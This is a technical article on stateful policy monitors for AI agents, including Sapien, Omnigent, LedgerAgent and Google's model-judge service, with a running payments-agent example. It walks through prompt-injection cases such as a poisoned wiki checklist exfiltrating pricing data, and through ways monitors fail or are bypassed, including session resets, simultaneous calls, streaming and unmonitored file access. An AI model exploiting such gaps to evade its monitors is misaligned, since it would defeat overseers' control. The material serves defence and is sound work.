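The `||` operator, called *shuffle*, suits requests with several independent subtasks. Without it, the policy would have to list every acceptable order. Two subtasks of two steps each can interleave in six ways, and three such subtasks in 90.

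The monitor allows a call if the session so far, with that call added, is the beginning of some permitted sequence. Under `read_inbox . send_email`, it allows an email only after the agent has read the inbox.

A policy can also restrict a call's arguments. Each argument can have a fixed value or a *predicate*, a short Python function that takes the proposed value and returns true or false. Writing `@name` after a call saves its arguments and result in a variable that later predicates can read. Suppose a user tells the payments agent to pay Acme's $900 invoice. A suitable policy would be:

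```
lookup_account(name="Acme")@acme .
transfer_funds(destination=PREDICATE(is_acme), amount=900)

def is_acme(destination):
    return destination == acme.result
```

This enforces Rule 3 and much more. The agent can't look up another supplier, change the amount, pay twice or send an email. A company-wide rule couldn't be this strict, because other users will ask for different things.

If a saved call repeats, the variable holds a list. For example, the agent might read any number of emails and then forward only one that is in the list and came from Acme. In principle, a predicate could enforce Rule 2 by adding up a list of earlier transfers.

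#### Holes in the policy

For a request such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the detailed rules have to wait until the agent has read the list. The initial policy permits only fetching the page and leaves a hole for the rest:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

After fetching the page, the agent calls a special tool to fill the hole. Sapien then runs `gen_todo`, a function that puts the page's text into an instruction ("Do these tasks: ..."). A model writes a smaller policy from that instruction, and Sapien inserts the policy where the hole was. If the page asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of a file, the new policy permits one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

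This lets text from a web page influence the policy, which seems to invite prompt injection. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has made the list part of the request, and that an attacker who can edit it could simply add a malicious task. This argument is convincing for a private to-do list but weaker for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice", because a stranger may have written the notice. In their security tests, they assume the worst and treat a hole filled from an attacker's text as permission for every tool.

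#### Questions for a model

A predicate can call `verify_with_ai` to ask a language model a yes-or-no question about meaning, such as whether Alice's email faithfully summarizes the file. The model receives only the material it needs, in this case the file and the proposed email, not the whole session.

Hidden text in the file could still trick the model into answering "yes". The other conditions would limit the damage to one email to Alice, but the attacker could choose what that email contained.

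### From an expression to an automaton

Sapien compiles each policy into a *nondeterministic finite automaton*, which resembles Schneider's security automaton. "Nondeterministic" means one call can lead to several possible next states. Each call in the expression becomes a transition between two states. Sequences, choices and repetitions add links that the automaton can follow without a call.

For a shuffle, the automaton's state records the progress of both subtasks. If each subtask has three states, the combination has nine, and each additional three-state subtask triples the total.

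Unlike in an ordinary automaton, what may happen next in Sapien depends on the saved variables as well as the state. The monitor therefore tracks *configurations*, which are pairs of an automaton state and a set of variable values. It allows a call if at least one configuration permits it. When the result arrives, the monitor updates the configurations that permitted the call and discards the others.

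The paper's example is an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. For each subtask, the agent searches the inbox and then acts on the result. L0, L1 and L2 are the stages of the invoice subtask, and R0, R1 and R2 are the stages of the reply. The variable `inv` holds the search result for the invoice, and `bob` holds the search result for Bob's question.

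| Step | Call | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (L0, R0), nothing saved |
| 1 | Search for "Bob" | (L1, R0) with `inv` = search 1, or (L0, R1) with `bob` = search 1 |
| 2 | Search for "Acme" | (L1, R1) with `inv` = search 1 and `bob` = search 2, or (L1, R1) with `inv` = search 2 and `bob` = search 1 |
| 3 | Forward email 9 | (L2, R1) with `inv` = search 2 and `bob` = search 1 |
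| 4 | Reply to email 7 | (L2, R2) with the same values |

A person can guess from the word "Bob" which subtask the search in step 1 belongs to. The agent might equally search for "invoice" or a date, so the policy doesn't restrict the wording of searches, and the monitor keeps both possibilities. After step 2, both configurations have the same automaton state but opposite variable values. Step 3 eliminates one of them, because email 9 passes the test for an Acme invoice only if `inv` is search 2.

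If the monitor had stored only the automaton state, it couldn't have determined which search the forwarded email had to come from. If it had assumed at step 1 that the agent was looking for the invoice, it would have refused a correct call at step 3.

Tracking every possibility takes more work as the number of subtasks grows. With three subtasks that each begin with a search, there are six configurations after three searches. The policy can also be stricter than intended. It allows one search per subtask, so the monitor would refuse a third search even if one of the first two had found nothing.

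### How a model writes the policy, and where it goes wrong

A language model called the *policy generator* writes the policy for each task before the agent starts work. It receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, including the format of each tool's results. It sees emails, web pages and other data from the session only when it fills a hole, so an attacker who controls only such data can't influence the initial policy.

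Generating a policy takes two model calls. In the first, the model writes a draft and explains its reasoning. In the second, it checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, such as invalid syntax or a missing tool for reading data, and writes the final version. Its instructions are to use code wherever possible and `verify_with_ai` only for questions that code can't answer.

Because of this isolation, the generator has to predict what the data will look like, and it can be wrong. If the payments company's database lists the supplier as "Acme Ltd", a lookup of "Acme" may find nothing, and the policy above would refuse any other name. In one of the paper's tests, the user asked for a change to a rent "standing order". The database stored it as a one-time payment, and the model that answered the policy's yes-or-no question interpreted the request too literally and rejected the update.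 The generator may also leave out a tool the agent needs, or fail to anticipate a workaround for a broken tool.

Mistakes that make a policy too permissive are harder to notice, because the task still succeeds. One generated policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, so a hijacked agent could have redirected the money. Another misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that an automatic comparison with the tool's documentation would catch the misspelling.

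Vague requests lead to loose policies. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people named Bob, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker.

Nobody reviews these policies before they take effect. A company that needs to guarantee a limit, such as the $5,000 cap, shouldn't depend on a model to include it in every policy. It could enforce the cap with a separate fixed rule and use Sapien to restrict each task further.

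### Omnigent: a function with memory

In Omnigent, the Databricks tool that adds policies to existing agents, a rule is an ordinary function. As Zaharia and colleagues define it, the function takes the rule's old state and a new event, which can be a tool call, a tool's result, or a message to or from the model. It returns any changes to the state and a decision to allow the event, deny it, alter it or ask the user. Omnigent's server stores the state separately for each rule and session, and passes it back to the function at the next event.

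In simplified notation, Rule 2 looks like this:

```
def transfer_cap(state, event):
    total = state.get("total", 0)
    if event.tool == "transfer_funds":
        if event.type == "call" and total + event.amount > 5000:
            return {}, DENY
        if event.type == "success":
            return {"total": total + event.amount}, ALLOW
    return {}, ALLOW
```

In the six-call session, the two successful transfers raise the total to $4,000. The function then denies the third and returns no changes, so the total stays the same.

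An author can use any calculation the programming language allows, and most programmers could read this function without learning a policy language. But the author also has to handle details that Dogwood or Sapien would take care of. For example, this function counts only successful transfers, so it can miss one that is still in progress. If it counted calls instead, the total could include a transfer that another rule had denied.

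#### Documents and risk scores

The Google Drive policy described earlier can work the same way. Its state would be the set of documents the agent has created and a flag for whether the agent has opened a confidential document. The "no write-down" rule comes from the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic scheme for protecting secrets.

The risk-score policy stores only a number. Sinha and Zaharia tested it in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks* on an agent that reviews a company's vendors. The agent reads a checklist from a shared wiki, opens the vendors' documents and emails a summary to the reviewers. An attacker has added a line to the checklist telling the agent to send a copy to an "external compliance archive".

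With no policy, the agent sent confidential pricing terms to the attacker's address. Sinha and Zaharia then added a policy that raised a score by 30 points for each document read and blocked email once the score reached 50. Reading two documents brought the score to 60, so Omnigent denied the email.

The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but its settings are crude. The score doesn't depend on the recipient, so after reading two documents the agent can't email the legitimate reviewers either, even though that is its job. After one document, the score is 30 and the agent can still send the document's contents to the attacker. Rule 1 would handle both cases better, provided the document is labeled "confidential" and the reviewers work for the company. Sinha and Zaharia suggest asking a person instead of blocking, which would let routine reviews finish but require an approval each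 time.

A score is more useful when no single event is decisive. Users can choose how many points each action adds, so a routine call might add one or two points and one involving a highly confidential document many more. But a reviewer can't easily tell what a threshold of 50 permits without working through the combinations of actions.

Omnigent can also enforce a rule against the lethal trifecta, using flags for private data and untrusted content. In *Innocent until combined*, Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja let a person assign tools to these categories in the agent's configuration, which the agent can't change. Otherwise, injected text could persuade the agent to reclassify a confidential document as public. A search that finds no private document doesn't set the private-data flag, so a support agent can read a customer's ticket and send a password-reset link.

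The test is too easy to support their claim that the rule causes no false alarms. Many support tickets require the agent to look up private information before it replies. Both flags would then be set, and the rule would block the legitimate reply to the customer as well as any theft.

#### Who can add or change a rule

Omnigent's agents can browse the available policies and propose new ones, which a person has to approve. They have no tool for editing or removing policies. An approved addition can't cancel an existing policy, because a single denial overrides every other decision.

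The managed service, which is in beta, supports only built-in contextual policies, according to Databricks. Companies that want to write their own functions need the open-source version. The built-in policies include a budget rule that asks the user for approval at a first threshold and, at a second, blocks an expensive model until the agent switches to a cheaper one. A daily limit for each user can supplement the session budget, which stops people from getting around that budget by starting new sessions.

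### LedgerAgent: checks against a record of tool results

LedgerAgent, the customer-service system mentioned earlier, separates the state from the rules. A *ledger* stores the records that tools have returned, and the rules are predicates that read it. All of the predicates share this one ledger, whereas each of Omnigent's functions keeps its own state.

Each record has a fixed address in the ledger. When the agent reads order 1234, the whole order goes to `orders.1234`, and the customer's profile goes to `user`. A developer writes the list of addresses once for each domain, such as retail or air travel. Ordinary code then fills the ledger without using a model.

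Only successful reads update these records. If the agent changes an order, the ledger keeps the old version until the agent reads the order again. *LedgerAgent* uses this rule so that the ledger contains only what the external system has reported, not the expected results of changes. As a result, a check may rely on outdated data. Agent-C avoids this by querying the tool's data during the check.

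The system also adds the ledger to the model's prompt before every response, so the agent doesn't have to search a long conversation for an order's status. This helps it propose the right call to begin with. The predicates then check any call that would change something, while reads always go ahead. There are three possible outcomes:

- **ALLOW:** the call runs unchanged.
- **REVISE:** the system removes the call and tells the model which rule it broke, so the model can correct it.
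- **BLOCK:** the system refuses the requested action.

In one retail test, a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on a Mastercard. The agent had read the order, which showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, but it agreed to use the Mastercard. The Mastercard was in the customer's profile, so a general check on payment methods passed. A second predicate compared it with the order's payment history and returned REVISE, because refunds could go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent explained this to the customer, who accepted a refund to the gift card, and the corrected call went through.

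In an airline test, a customer demanded a refund for a basic-economy ticket and said in advance that they would not accept "no" for an answer. The airline allowed customers to cancel such a ticket only within 24 hours of booking, with travel insurance, or after the airline had cancelled a flight. The model proposed the cancellation, but the system blocked it because the ledger showed that none of these conditions held. The customer's insistence couldn't affect the decision because the predicates used only reservation data, not the conversation.

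The method suits Rules 1 and 3, which depend on a record's label and on the accounts that lookups have returned. For Rule 2, the predicate would need either a tool that lists the session's transfers or the log of completed changes that LedgerAgent keeps alongside the records.

A developer also has to decide how rules treat missing data. LedgerAgent returns REVISE if a rule requires evidence that the ledger lacks, but otherwise it doesn't treat a missing record as a violation. Rule 3 has to require evidence, because without that requirement an agent that had made no lookups could pay anyone.

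Developers write the predicates by hand. The experiments used 28 of them, with 12 for retail, 10 for airlines and 6 for telecoms. Any rule that developers forget, or that depends on unstructured text, is left to the model.

### A model as the judge

A company can write its rules in English instead of code and ask a language model whether each call complies. Google sells such a service under the name *semantic governance*. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the service's policy engine uses a design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, who also worked on Sapien. But Sapien's model writes a policy that code then enforces, whereas Google's service consults a model about every proposed call.

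Google Cloud places the check at a gateway between the agent and its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the judge the call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it obeys the rules. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces it with an explanation of the refusal, so the harness never receives the call.

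Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance agent whose only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it, even though no rule mentions deletion.

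The deletion shows that a judge's main advantage is its ability to stop harms nobody anticipated. It can also recognise unreleased results after the agent has paraphrased them, when a label on the original file might not help.

#### Why the verdicts vary

The judge is a language model, and Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns in the same article that its verdicts "may vary". Sehrawat recommends trying a rule in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, and using the service alongside other controls. The judge must also be given any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. The service doesn't check streamed responses, so an agent that uses streaming bypasses it.

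Google Cloud advises authors to state exact limits in natural-language rules, because a model handles "$50" better than "reasonable", and to use the same terms as the tools' descriptions. But one of its recommended rules limits account credits to "a maximum of $50 per interaction", which is ambiguous. Suppose an agent gives a customer two $30 credits. Both are allowed if "interaction" means one call, but the second is not if it means the whole conversation. An author writing this rule in code would have to choose whether the limit applies to each call or to the whole conversation.

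In another example from Google's documentation, a rule forbids an agent to start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a named vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge accepts this as documentation. A dishonest or mistaken user could write the same sentence. If a stateful rule required a result from an approval tool, the user's statement would not be enough. NOMOS deliberately excludes unverified claims of this kind.

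A judge is stateful in that it reads the conversation. To apply Rule 2, though, it has to find the earlier transfers in that text and add them up again at every call. A capable model will usually get this right, but a stored total takes less compute and doesn't depend on the model finding every transfer in a long history.

#### Judging the whole trajectory

Snowflake, a data company, uses models to look for dangerous behaviour across an agent's whole *trajectory*, its sequence of actions. A small model screens each trajectory, and a more capable one examines those that look suspicious. The second model also receives information from outside the session, such as the user's role and permissions. Both models return a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score. Security staff then investigate, so the system detects harm but doesn't block individual calls as a monitor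 would.

In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the system at first found risky activity by every user. Once it accounted for the testers' permissions, it issued no alerts. In another trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were ordinary software development that resembled an attacker mapping a network.

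Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 trajectories a day. The system flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36, which is few enough for people to investigate. Because real incidents were so rare in the trials, these figures are little help in estimating how many dangerous sessions the system misses.

### Choosing between them

| | Sapien | Omnigent | LedgerAgent | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
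| Expressiveness | Order, data from earlier calls and narrow questions of meaning | Anything a program can compute from the session's events | Conditions on structured records that the agent has read | Anything that plain language can describe, including intent |
| Predictability | Fixed once the policy exists, except for questions to a model | Fixed, if the function uses only code | Fixed | Verdicts may vary |
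| Ease of review | Short policies, but a new one for every task | Readable to programmers, but bugs can hide in the state updates | Small separate checks and a visible record | Rules anyone can read, but with uncertain effects |
| Who writes the rule | A model, for each task | A programmer, or Databricks for built-in rules | A developer, for each domain | Compliance staff or an administrator |

The model judge's advantage in review is smaller than it seems. A compliance officer can read and approve an English rule, but that approval doesn't cover the decisions a model will later derive from it. The officer may need a programmer's help to read one of LedgerAgent's predicates, but the predicate always gives the same result for the same call and ledger.

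Omnigent's functions could enforce all three of the payments company's rules, which concern totals, labels and account numbers, so there is little reason to give them to a judge. A judge would be more useful for a requirement such as "tell suppliers only what they need to know about their own invoices", which code can't check by comparing stored values. If the judge can only refuse calls that the coded rules would allow, a wrong verdict may block a legitimate email or let a careless one through, but it can't raise the $5,000 cap.

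## What the session record must contain

A correct policy still produces wrong decisions if the session record has gaps. Suppose the payments agent has looked up an account, read a confidential record and transferred $4,000. If the monitor loses the lookup, Rule 3 blocks a legitimate transfer and somebody will probably complain. If it loses the confidential read, the agent can email an outsider, and if it loses the transfer, the agent can spend another $5,000, in both cases without anyone getting an error message.

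Events missing from the record make Rule 3 stricter, because it permits a call only if the record contains a certain event, but they make Rules 1 and 2 looser, because those rules forbid a call based on what the record contains.

### Where a session starts and ends

On AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, the calling application chooses a session ID and sends it with every request. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a request without an ID fails if the policy engine contains a temporal rule. Rejecting these requests is safer than giving each one a new ID, because the gateway would then check each one against an empty history. The gateway creates a session when it first receives an ID. The application can't close the session, which expires after 24 hours without activity.

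The gateway also ties each session to the caller's login. If two users send the same session ID, they get separate histories, so one can't use up the other's limit or rely on the other's lookups. On a gateway that doesn't authenticate callers, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history. AWS calls temporal rules on such a gateway "advisory only".

AWS describes four ways to choose the ID, which would affect the payments agent as follows:

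| New ID for each | Rule 2 | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The cap applies to each transfer separately | Never blocks an email |
| Task, such as one invoice | $5,000 per task | The flag clears when the next task begins |
| Conversation | $5,000 per conversation | The flag clears when the next conversation begins |
| User | $5,000 per user in any 24 hours | One confidential record blocks outside email for 24 hours, even in unrelated tasks |

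AWS recommends one session per conversation. For Rule 1, the agent's memory has to reset with each new session. If the application starts a new session but leaves the old conversation in the model's input, the agent still has the text of the confidential record, but the monitor's flag has reset to "no".

A long session can cause the same problem. AgentCore's rules cover at most the last 24 hours, but a session in regular use can last longer. An agent that read a confidential record on Monday morning could email an outsider on Tuesday afternoon, with the record still in its conversation. The company can avoid both problems by clearing the agent's conversation at the start of each new session and at least once a day.

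The session ID must also stay with a request as it passes through several services. In AWS's design, the first gateway puts the ID and the caller's identity into a signed token. AWS's services renew the token as the request moves on, and no component can alter it. This works only within one AWS account and one Region.

### Limits across sessions

The total counted toward a per-session cap resets to zero in every new session. In the six-call session, the monitor blocked a third transfer of $2,000 because the agent had already spent $4,000. If the application opened a new session and the agent repeated its lookup, the same transfer would pass and the supplier would receive $6,000 in total. AWS therefore warns that a per-session limit is not a security control against a caller who chooses the session ID.

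The company's application can keep the model from accessing the ID, so injected text can't reset the total directly. But an attacker who can trigger new tasks, for example by sending many invoices, may still get a new $5,000 allowance with each one.

Reusing one ID per user gives a rolling daily cap, but only if the application always sends the right ID. Two employees would still have separate totals, because their logins are part of what identifies a session. AgentCore's 24-hour window also rules out weekly and monthly caps.

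A reliable cap across sessions needs several things that a session history doesn't provide:

- The total has to belong to something that neither the agent nor its caller can change, such as the bank account that the money leaves.
- Every session has to use the same total.
- The monitor has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two sessions could both read a total of $4,000 and each approve another $1,000.
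- If the total is unavailable, the monitor has to refuse the transfer.

AWS offers counters that don't depend on the session ID. Its *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains how to group traffic by caller, tool or other properties and limit each group. But by default, the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service is unavailable, and AWS advises customers not to rely on these limits alone for security.

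The counters also don't measure money. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the request limits apply per second or per minute, and other limits count the tokens a model processes. These limits could slow down an agent stuck in a loop of transfers, but they can't cap the dollars it moves in a day. The company would do better to enforce that cap in its payment system, which handles the transfers from every session.

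### Changing the rules during a session

AgentCore ends open sessions when somebody adds or updates a temporal rule because, according to AWS's documentation, a history is meaningful only under the rules in effect when the session started. The gateway records a lookup that the policy allows as a response and one that it denies as an error, so a history built under old rules may contain errors where a new rule needs responses. Restarting the session also ensures that each event has the fields that the current rules expect.

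After the change, the next request in an old session fails with a conflict error. AWS's remedy is to start a new session and send the request again, but an application that does this automatically can bypass Rule 2. Suppose the agent has spent $4,000 when somebody adds an unrelated rule about invoices. The agent's next request, a $2,000 transfer, fails. The application opens a new session, the agent repeats the lookup, and the gateway allows the transfer because the new session's total is only $2,000.

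The flag for Rule 1 also resets, even if the confidential record is still in the agent's conversation. The application should therefore hand an interrupted task to a person, or the company could change its rules at night, when no tasks are in progress. A company that runs its own monitor and keeps full traces could instead replay the traces under the new rules, as Sapien does.

Rule changes may become more frequent as companies automate policy writing. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, now in preview, that uses a language model to draft policies and later proposes updates based on records of recent agent activity. People review each update before it takes effect, so they can pick a time when it won't interrupt a payment.

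### Simultaneous calls

A model can request several tools in one reply, and the harness may run them at the same time. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. The cap is $5,000. The outcome depends on whether the rule adds up completed transfers (responses) or allowed requests:

| Transfer | Completed so far | Decision if the rule sums responses | Requests, including this one | Decision if the rule sums requests |
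|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allowed | $2,000 | Allowed |
| Second | $0 | Allowed | $4,000 | Allowed |
| Third | $0 | Allowed | $6,000 | Denied |

If the policy counts only responses, the agent moves $6,000, because all three $2,000 transfers are checked before any of them completes. Adding the current request to the completed transfers doesn't help, because the total is still only $2,000 at each check. That version would block the third transfer if the three ran one after another, so a test that makes one call at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake.

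Summing requests works only if the monitor records each allowed request before it checks the next one. If it checked the three transfers in parallel, each check could start from the same empty history. AgentCore avoids this by processing one authorisation request per session at a time, although the transfers themselves can overlap. Because requests in the same session are processed one at a time, AWS advises customers to keep sessions narrow.

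To avoid counting failed transfers towards the cap, a company that writes its own monitor could keep two totals, one for money spent and one for money reserved:

1. When the agent requests a transfer, the monitor checks that spent, reserved and new amounts together come to at most $5,000.
2. If they do, it adds the new amount to the reserved total and sends the transfer.
3. If the bank confirms the transfer, the monitor moves the amount from reserved to spent.
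4. If the bank rejects it, the monitor removes the amount from the reserved total.

If the transfer times out, the amount should stay reserved until somebody finds out whether the money moved.

Simultaneous calls cause less trouble for the other two rules. If the agent requests a lookup and a transfer in the same reply, Rule 3 blocks the transfer unless an earlier lookup returned the same account. This is correct because the model wrote the account number before it had the lookup's result. If the agent requests a confidential record and an outside email together, the email can't contain anything from that record because the model wrote it before receiving the record.

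Rule 1 can fail, however, if the agent receives a result before the monitor has recorded it. AWS notes that AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes. An agent that acted quickly enough could email the confidential text before the response reached the history. The risk is probably small because a model usually takes seconds to write its next call, but a monitor can remove it by storing each result before passing it to the agent.

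### Actions that bypass the monitor

If an action doesn't pass through the monitor, it leaves no history for later decisions. This happens in Strands Box, AWS's sandbox, when the agent uses files that a user has given it direct access to.

Suppose a company forbids outgoing web requests after the agent has read customer data, and a user grants the agent direct access to the folder that holds the data. The agent can then read a customer's file and upload its contents. The monitor checks the upload against the rule but allows it, because the history doesn't include the direct read. According to Help Net Security, the fix is to leave such files off the direct-access list, so that the agent has to read them through the sandbox's shell or Python interpreter, both of which add its reads to the history.

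Similarly, AgentCore's temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and the agent it calls if the two are in different AWS accounts or Regions. AWS requires the gateway and all its targets to be in the same account and Region.

Sometimes a monitor can record an action that it can't block. For example, it can't stop a web search that runs on the model provider's servers, but it can add the search to the history afterwards and set a flag for untrusted text. For each rule, the company needs a list of every way the relevant events can happen. For Rule 1, this means every way to read a confidential record and every way to send an email.

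### Where recorded values come from

Rule 3 allows a transfer to an account that an earlier lookup returned, so the monitor has to track which values came from a lookup. Searching the conversation for text in the right format, such as "Recipient: 6630", is unreliable because the conversation also contains invoices and emails, and an attacker can write the same line in an invoice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that a single planted line usually defeated this kind of check.

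The remedy is to accept a value only from the response to a lookup that the agent actually made. The monitor gives each call an ID and checks that the result has the same one. Let `lookup(t)` mean that the agent called `lookup_account` with ID *t*, and let `result(t, a)` mean that the response to call *t* contained account *a*. Rule 3 then becomes:

```
FORALL a, m.  transfer(a, m) →
    ONCE (EXISTS t. result(t, a) AND ONCE lookup(t))
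```

A line planted in an invoice arrives in the response to `read_record`. That call's ID doesn't match any lookup, so the account in the line doesn't qualify, even if the line looks just like a genuine lookup result.

A policy can also introduce the problem by matching the wrong field. AWS's events store a tool's inputs, which the model wrote, separately from its outputs, which the tool returned. In its documentation, AWS correctly compares a transfer's destination with an account number in the lookup's *output*.

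In the private bank example in AWS's blog post, the text requires the portfolio in a trade to match one that the client lookup returned, but the printed rule compares only the profile IDs in the two calls' inputs. A hijacked agent could look up one client and then trade in another client's portfolio. The post's $60,000 cap is also flawed, because it adds up a cost field in the agent's requests for market prices and leaves out the trades themselves.

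Tying values to lookups doesn't help if the lookup tool returns bad data. A criminal who persuades an employee to change a supplier's bank details will get paid, because the lookup returns the new account. *Formal Runtime Verification* proposes three further conditions that would make this and related attacks harder:

- A trusted payee must have existed before the session began, so the agent can't add a payee and then look it up.
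- An approval must cover the exact payee and amount.
- A new payee needs explicit confirmation.

To stop the criminal in this example, the company would have to treat an old supplier with a new account number as a new payee.

### Twelve fields for each event

The same paper proposes a standard record for agent sessions, with twelve fields per event. The table shows how the payments company could use them.

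| Field | Possible content | Rules that need it |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Time limits, such as a lookup no more than an hour old |
| `actor` | The agent or person who acted | Approval by a manager, or by two different people |
| `tool` | `transfer_funds` | Rules 1, 2 and 3 |
| `action` | The type of action, such as a payment or an export | Rules that cover several tools |
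| `object` | The invoice or record involved | One refund per order |
| `recipient` | The destination account or email address | Rules 1 and 3 |
| `source` | The lookup that supplied a value | Rule 3 |
| `approval_id` | The approval that covers the call | One-time approvals |
| `session_id` | The session that the event belongs to | Rules 1, 2 and 3 |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | A condition before and after the call, such as whether an invoice is paid | Rules about the current state of a system |
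| `trust_domain` | Whether data came from a company system or an outsider | Rule 3, and the version of Rule 1 that also tracks untrusted text |

The list leaves out some data that the payments agent's rules depend on. Rule 2 needs the amount of each transfer, and Rule 1 needs the "confidential" label. Rule 3 needs the ID that links a result to its request, unless `source` contains it. AWS's event format covers these because it stores a request ID and all of a tool's declared inputs and outputs. It has no separate field for trust, so whoever writes a rule must name the tools whose results count.

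When the harness calls a tool, it already has the time, the tool and the recipient. It can record `state_after` only when the tool has finished, and `trust_domain` only if somebody has already decided which sources to trust. The paper says that recording the twelve fields adds little overhead because the harness has all of them at the time of the call, which is wrong for these two. The paper also points out that a field for approvals stays empty if the user never gets a chance to respond to a proposed action.

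### Storing the record

Whoever deploys the open-source version of Dogwood, AWS's policy language, is responsible for storage, according to AWS's documentation. The requirements InfoQ lists include trusted timestamps, authenticated events and consistent names for tools and fields.

The monitor should set the timestamps itself. If the agent's program supplied them, a hijacked agent could give an old approval a recent time. If the monitor runs on several machines, their clocks must also agree, or it may record a confidential read as happening after the email that followed it. AgentCore can log the timestamp it used to order each request, which helps when somebody later questions a decision.

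Authentication means that only the monitor or a trusted component can add events. Otherwise an attacker could insert a lookup that never happened. Consistent names matter because a harmless-looking change, such as renaming the `amount` field to `value`, may cause a rule that sums `amount` to miss every new transfer.

The record also has to survive a crash. If the monitor keeps the total transferred only in memory, a crash would reset that total to zero, just as a new session would. A monitor that can't recover the history should refuse transfers until somebody restores the total from the bank's records.

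A service with many customers must keep their histories apart. Mixing them could reveal one customer's data to another or produce wrong decisions. For example, one customer's lookup might authorise another's transfer, or one customer's spending might use up another's cap.

Tool-call histories contain sensitive data, so the company has to decide what to store and for how long. Rule 1 needs the label of a confidential record but not its text. Rule 3 only tests whether two account numbers are equal, so the monitor could store each number as a *keyed hash*, a code that it can compute only with a secret key. Storing less reduces the damage if somebody steals the history, but it limits what an investigator can reconstruct and which new rules the company can run on old sessions.

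AgentCore deletes events from the session history after 24 hours, so a company that needs a longer audit trail has to keep separate logs. A company that sets its own retention period must keep each event for as long as any rule may need it. For example, if a rule stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it reads confidential data, deleting the record of that read during the session could let the agent email them again.

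## Simulating sessions to test a policy

A company can test a policy without moving any money by running it on a session whose calls and results were written in advance. Such tests matter most for rules about session history, which Cedar's automated analysis can't check. According to InfoQ, AWS released the Dogwood interpreter for exploring and testing policies, not for authorising calls in production.

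### The simulator

A simulator runs the monitor's loop, but it reads each tool's result and the time from a script instead of running the tool and checking the computer's clock. Programmers call a prepared tool result a *stub*.

```
simulate(policy, session):
    state = empty
    verdicts = empty list

    for each step in session, with position 1, 2, 3, ...:
        now = step.time
        allowed, rule = policy.check(state, step.call, now)
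        append (position, allowed, rule) to verdicts
        if not allowed:
            return verdicts, "blocked", position, rule
        state = policy.update(state, step.call, step.result, now)

    return verdicts, "nothing blocked"
```

Given the six-call session, this program allows calls 1 to 4 and reports that Rule 2 blocked call 5. It gives no verdict on call 6.

Every test starts with an empty state. Otherwise, $4,000 left over from one test could make the next one fail, and the results would depend on the order of the tests. The controlled clock lets a developer test a one-hour limit in milliseconds by placing a transfer 59 minutes after the lookup in one test and 61 minutes after it in another. The simulator should use the same `check` and `update` functions as the live monitor, because versions rewritten for testing might not contain the same mistakes.

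This version finishes each call before it starts the next, so it can't reproduce the three overlapping transfers of $2,000 from the previous section. To make them overlap, the script has to list requests and results separately, with all three requests before the three confirmations. This test exposes a policy that adds up only completed transfers. The stubs should also include failures, such as a transfer that the bank rejects.

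### Why the simulator stops at the first block

Once the policy blocks a call, the rest of the script probably doesn't match what would happen, because it comes from a session in which that call went through. If the monitor halts the session, there are no more calls. If it refuses the call and lets the session continue, the agent reads the reason and may pay a smaller amount, ask the user or give up, and the script can't show which.

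Continuing after a blocked call can also make one mistake look like several. If a policy has no permit for lookups, Rule 3 also blocks every transfer. On a recorded session with one lookup and three transfers, a simulator that continued would report four blocked calls, all caused by the missing permit.

It makes sense to continue a simulated session after a refused call when the test is about the refusal. For example, AWS's rule against transfers in the three minutes after a denied balance lookup takes effect only once a lookup has been denied. To test it, the test author specifies what the agent does next, and the simulator records an error for the denied lookup instead of its stubbed result.

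### What ai-tool-guard can simulate

ai-tool-guard, a TypeScript library that adds policy checks to an agent's tools, has a function called `simulate()` that works differently. As ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* explains, each entry in its script contains a tool's name, the arguments and, optionally, facts about the user. The function checks the calls in order, continues after denials, and returns a verdict for every call. It skips rate limiters and approval handlers.

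The script has no place for tool results, so the function can't test Rule 1 or Rule 3, which depend on them. Transfer amounts are in the arguments, so it can test a version of Rule 2 whose condition keeps its own running total of requested amounts, but not one that counts only successful transfers, because the script doesn't show which ones succeeded.

A developer could work around the gap by adding a flag such as "has read a confidential record" to the user's attributes. That would test whether the rule reacts correctly to the flag, but not whether the monitor sets it at the right time, which is where many mistakes in stateful rules occur. The script also has no timestamps, so a whole day's transfers would count against a limit of three in five minutes as if they had happened almost at once.

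The library has a separate dry-run mode for live agents, which checks each call but returns a placeholder instead of running the tool. This is safe, but the placeholder for a lookup contains only the tool's name and arguments, so the agent doesn't get the account number it needs for its transfer. Stubs that return realistic results let the session get further.

### Sessions written by hand

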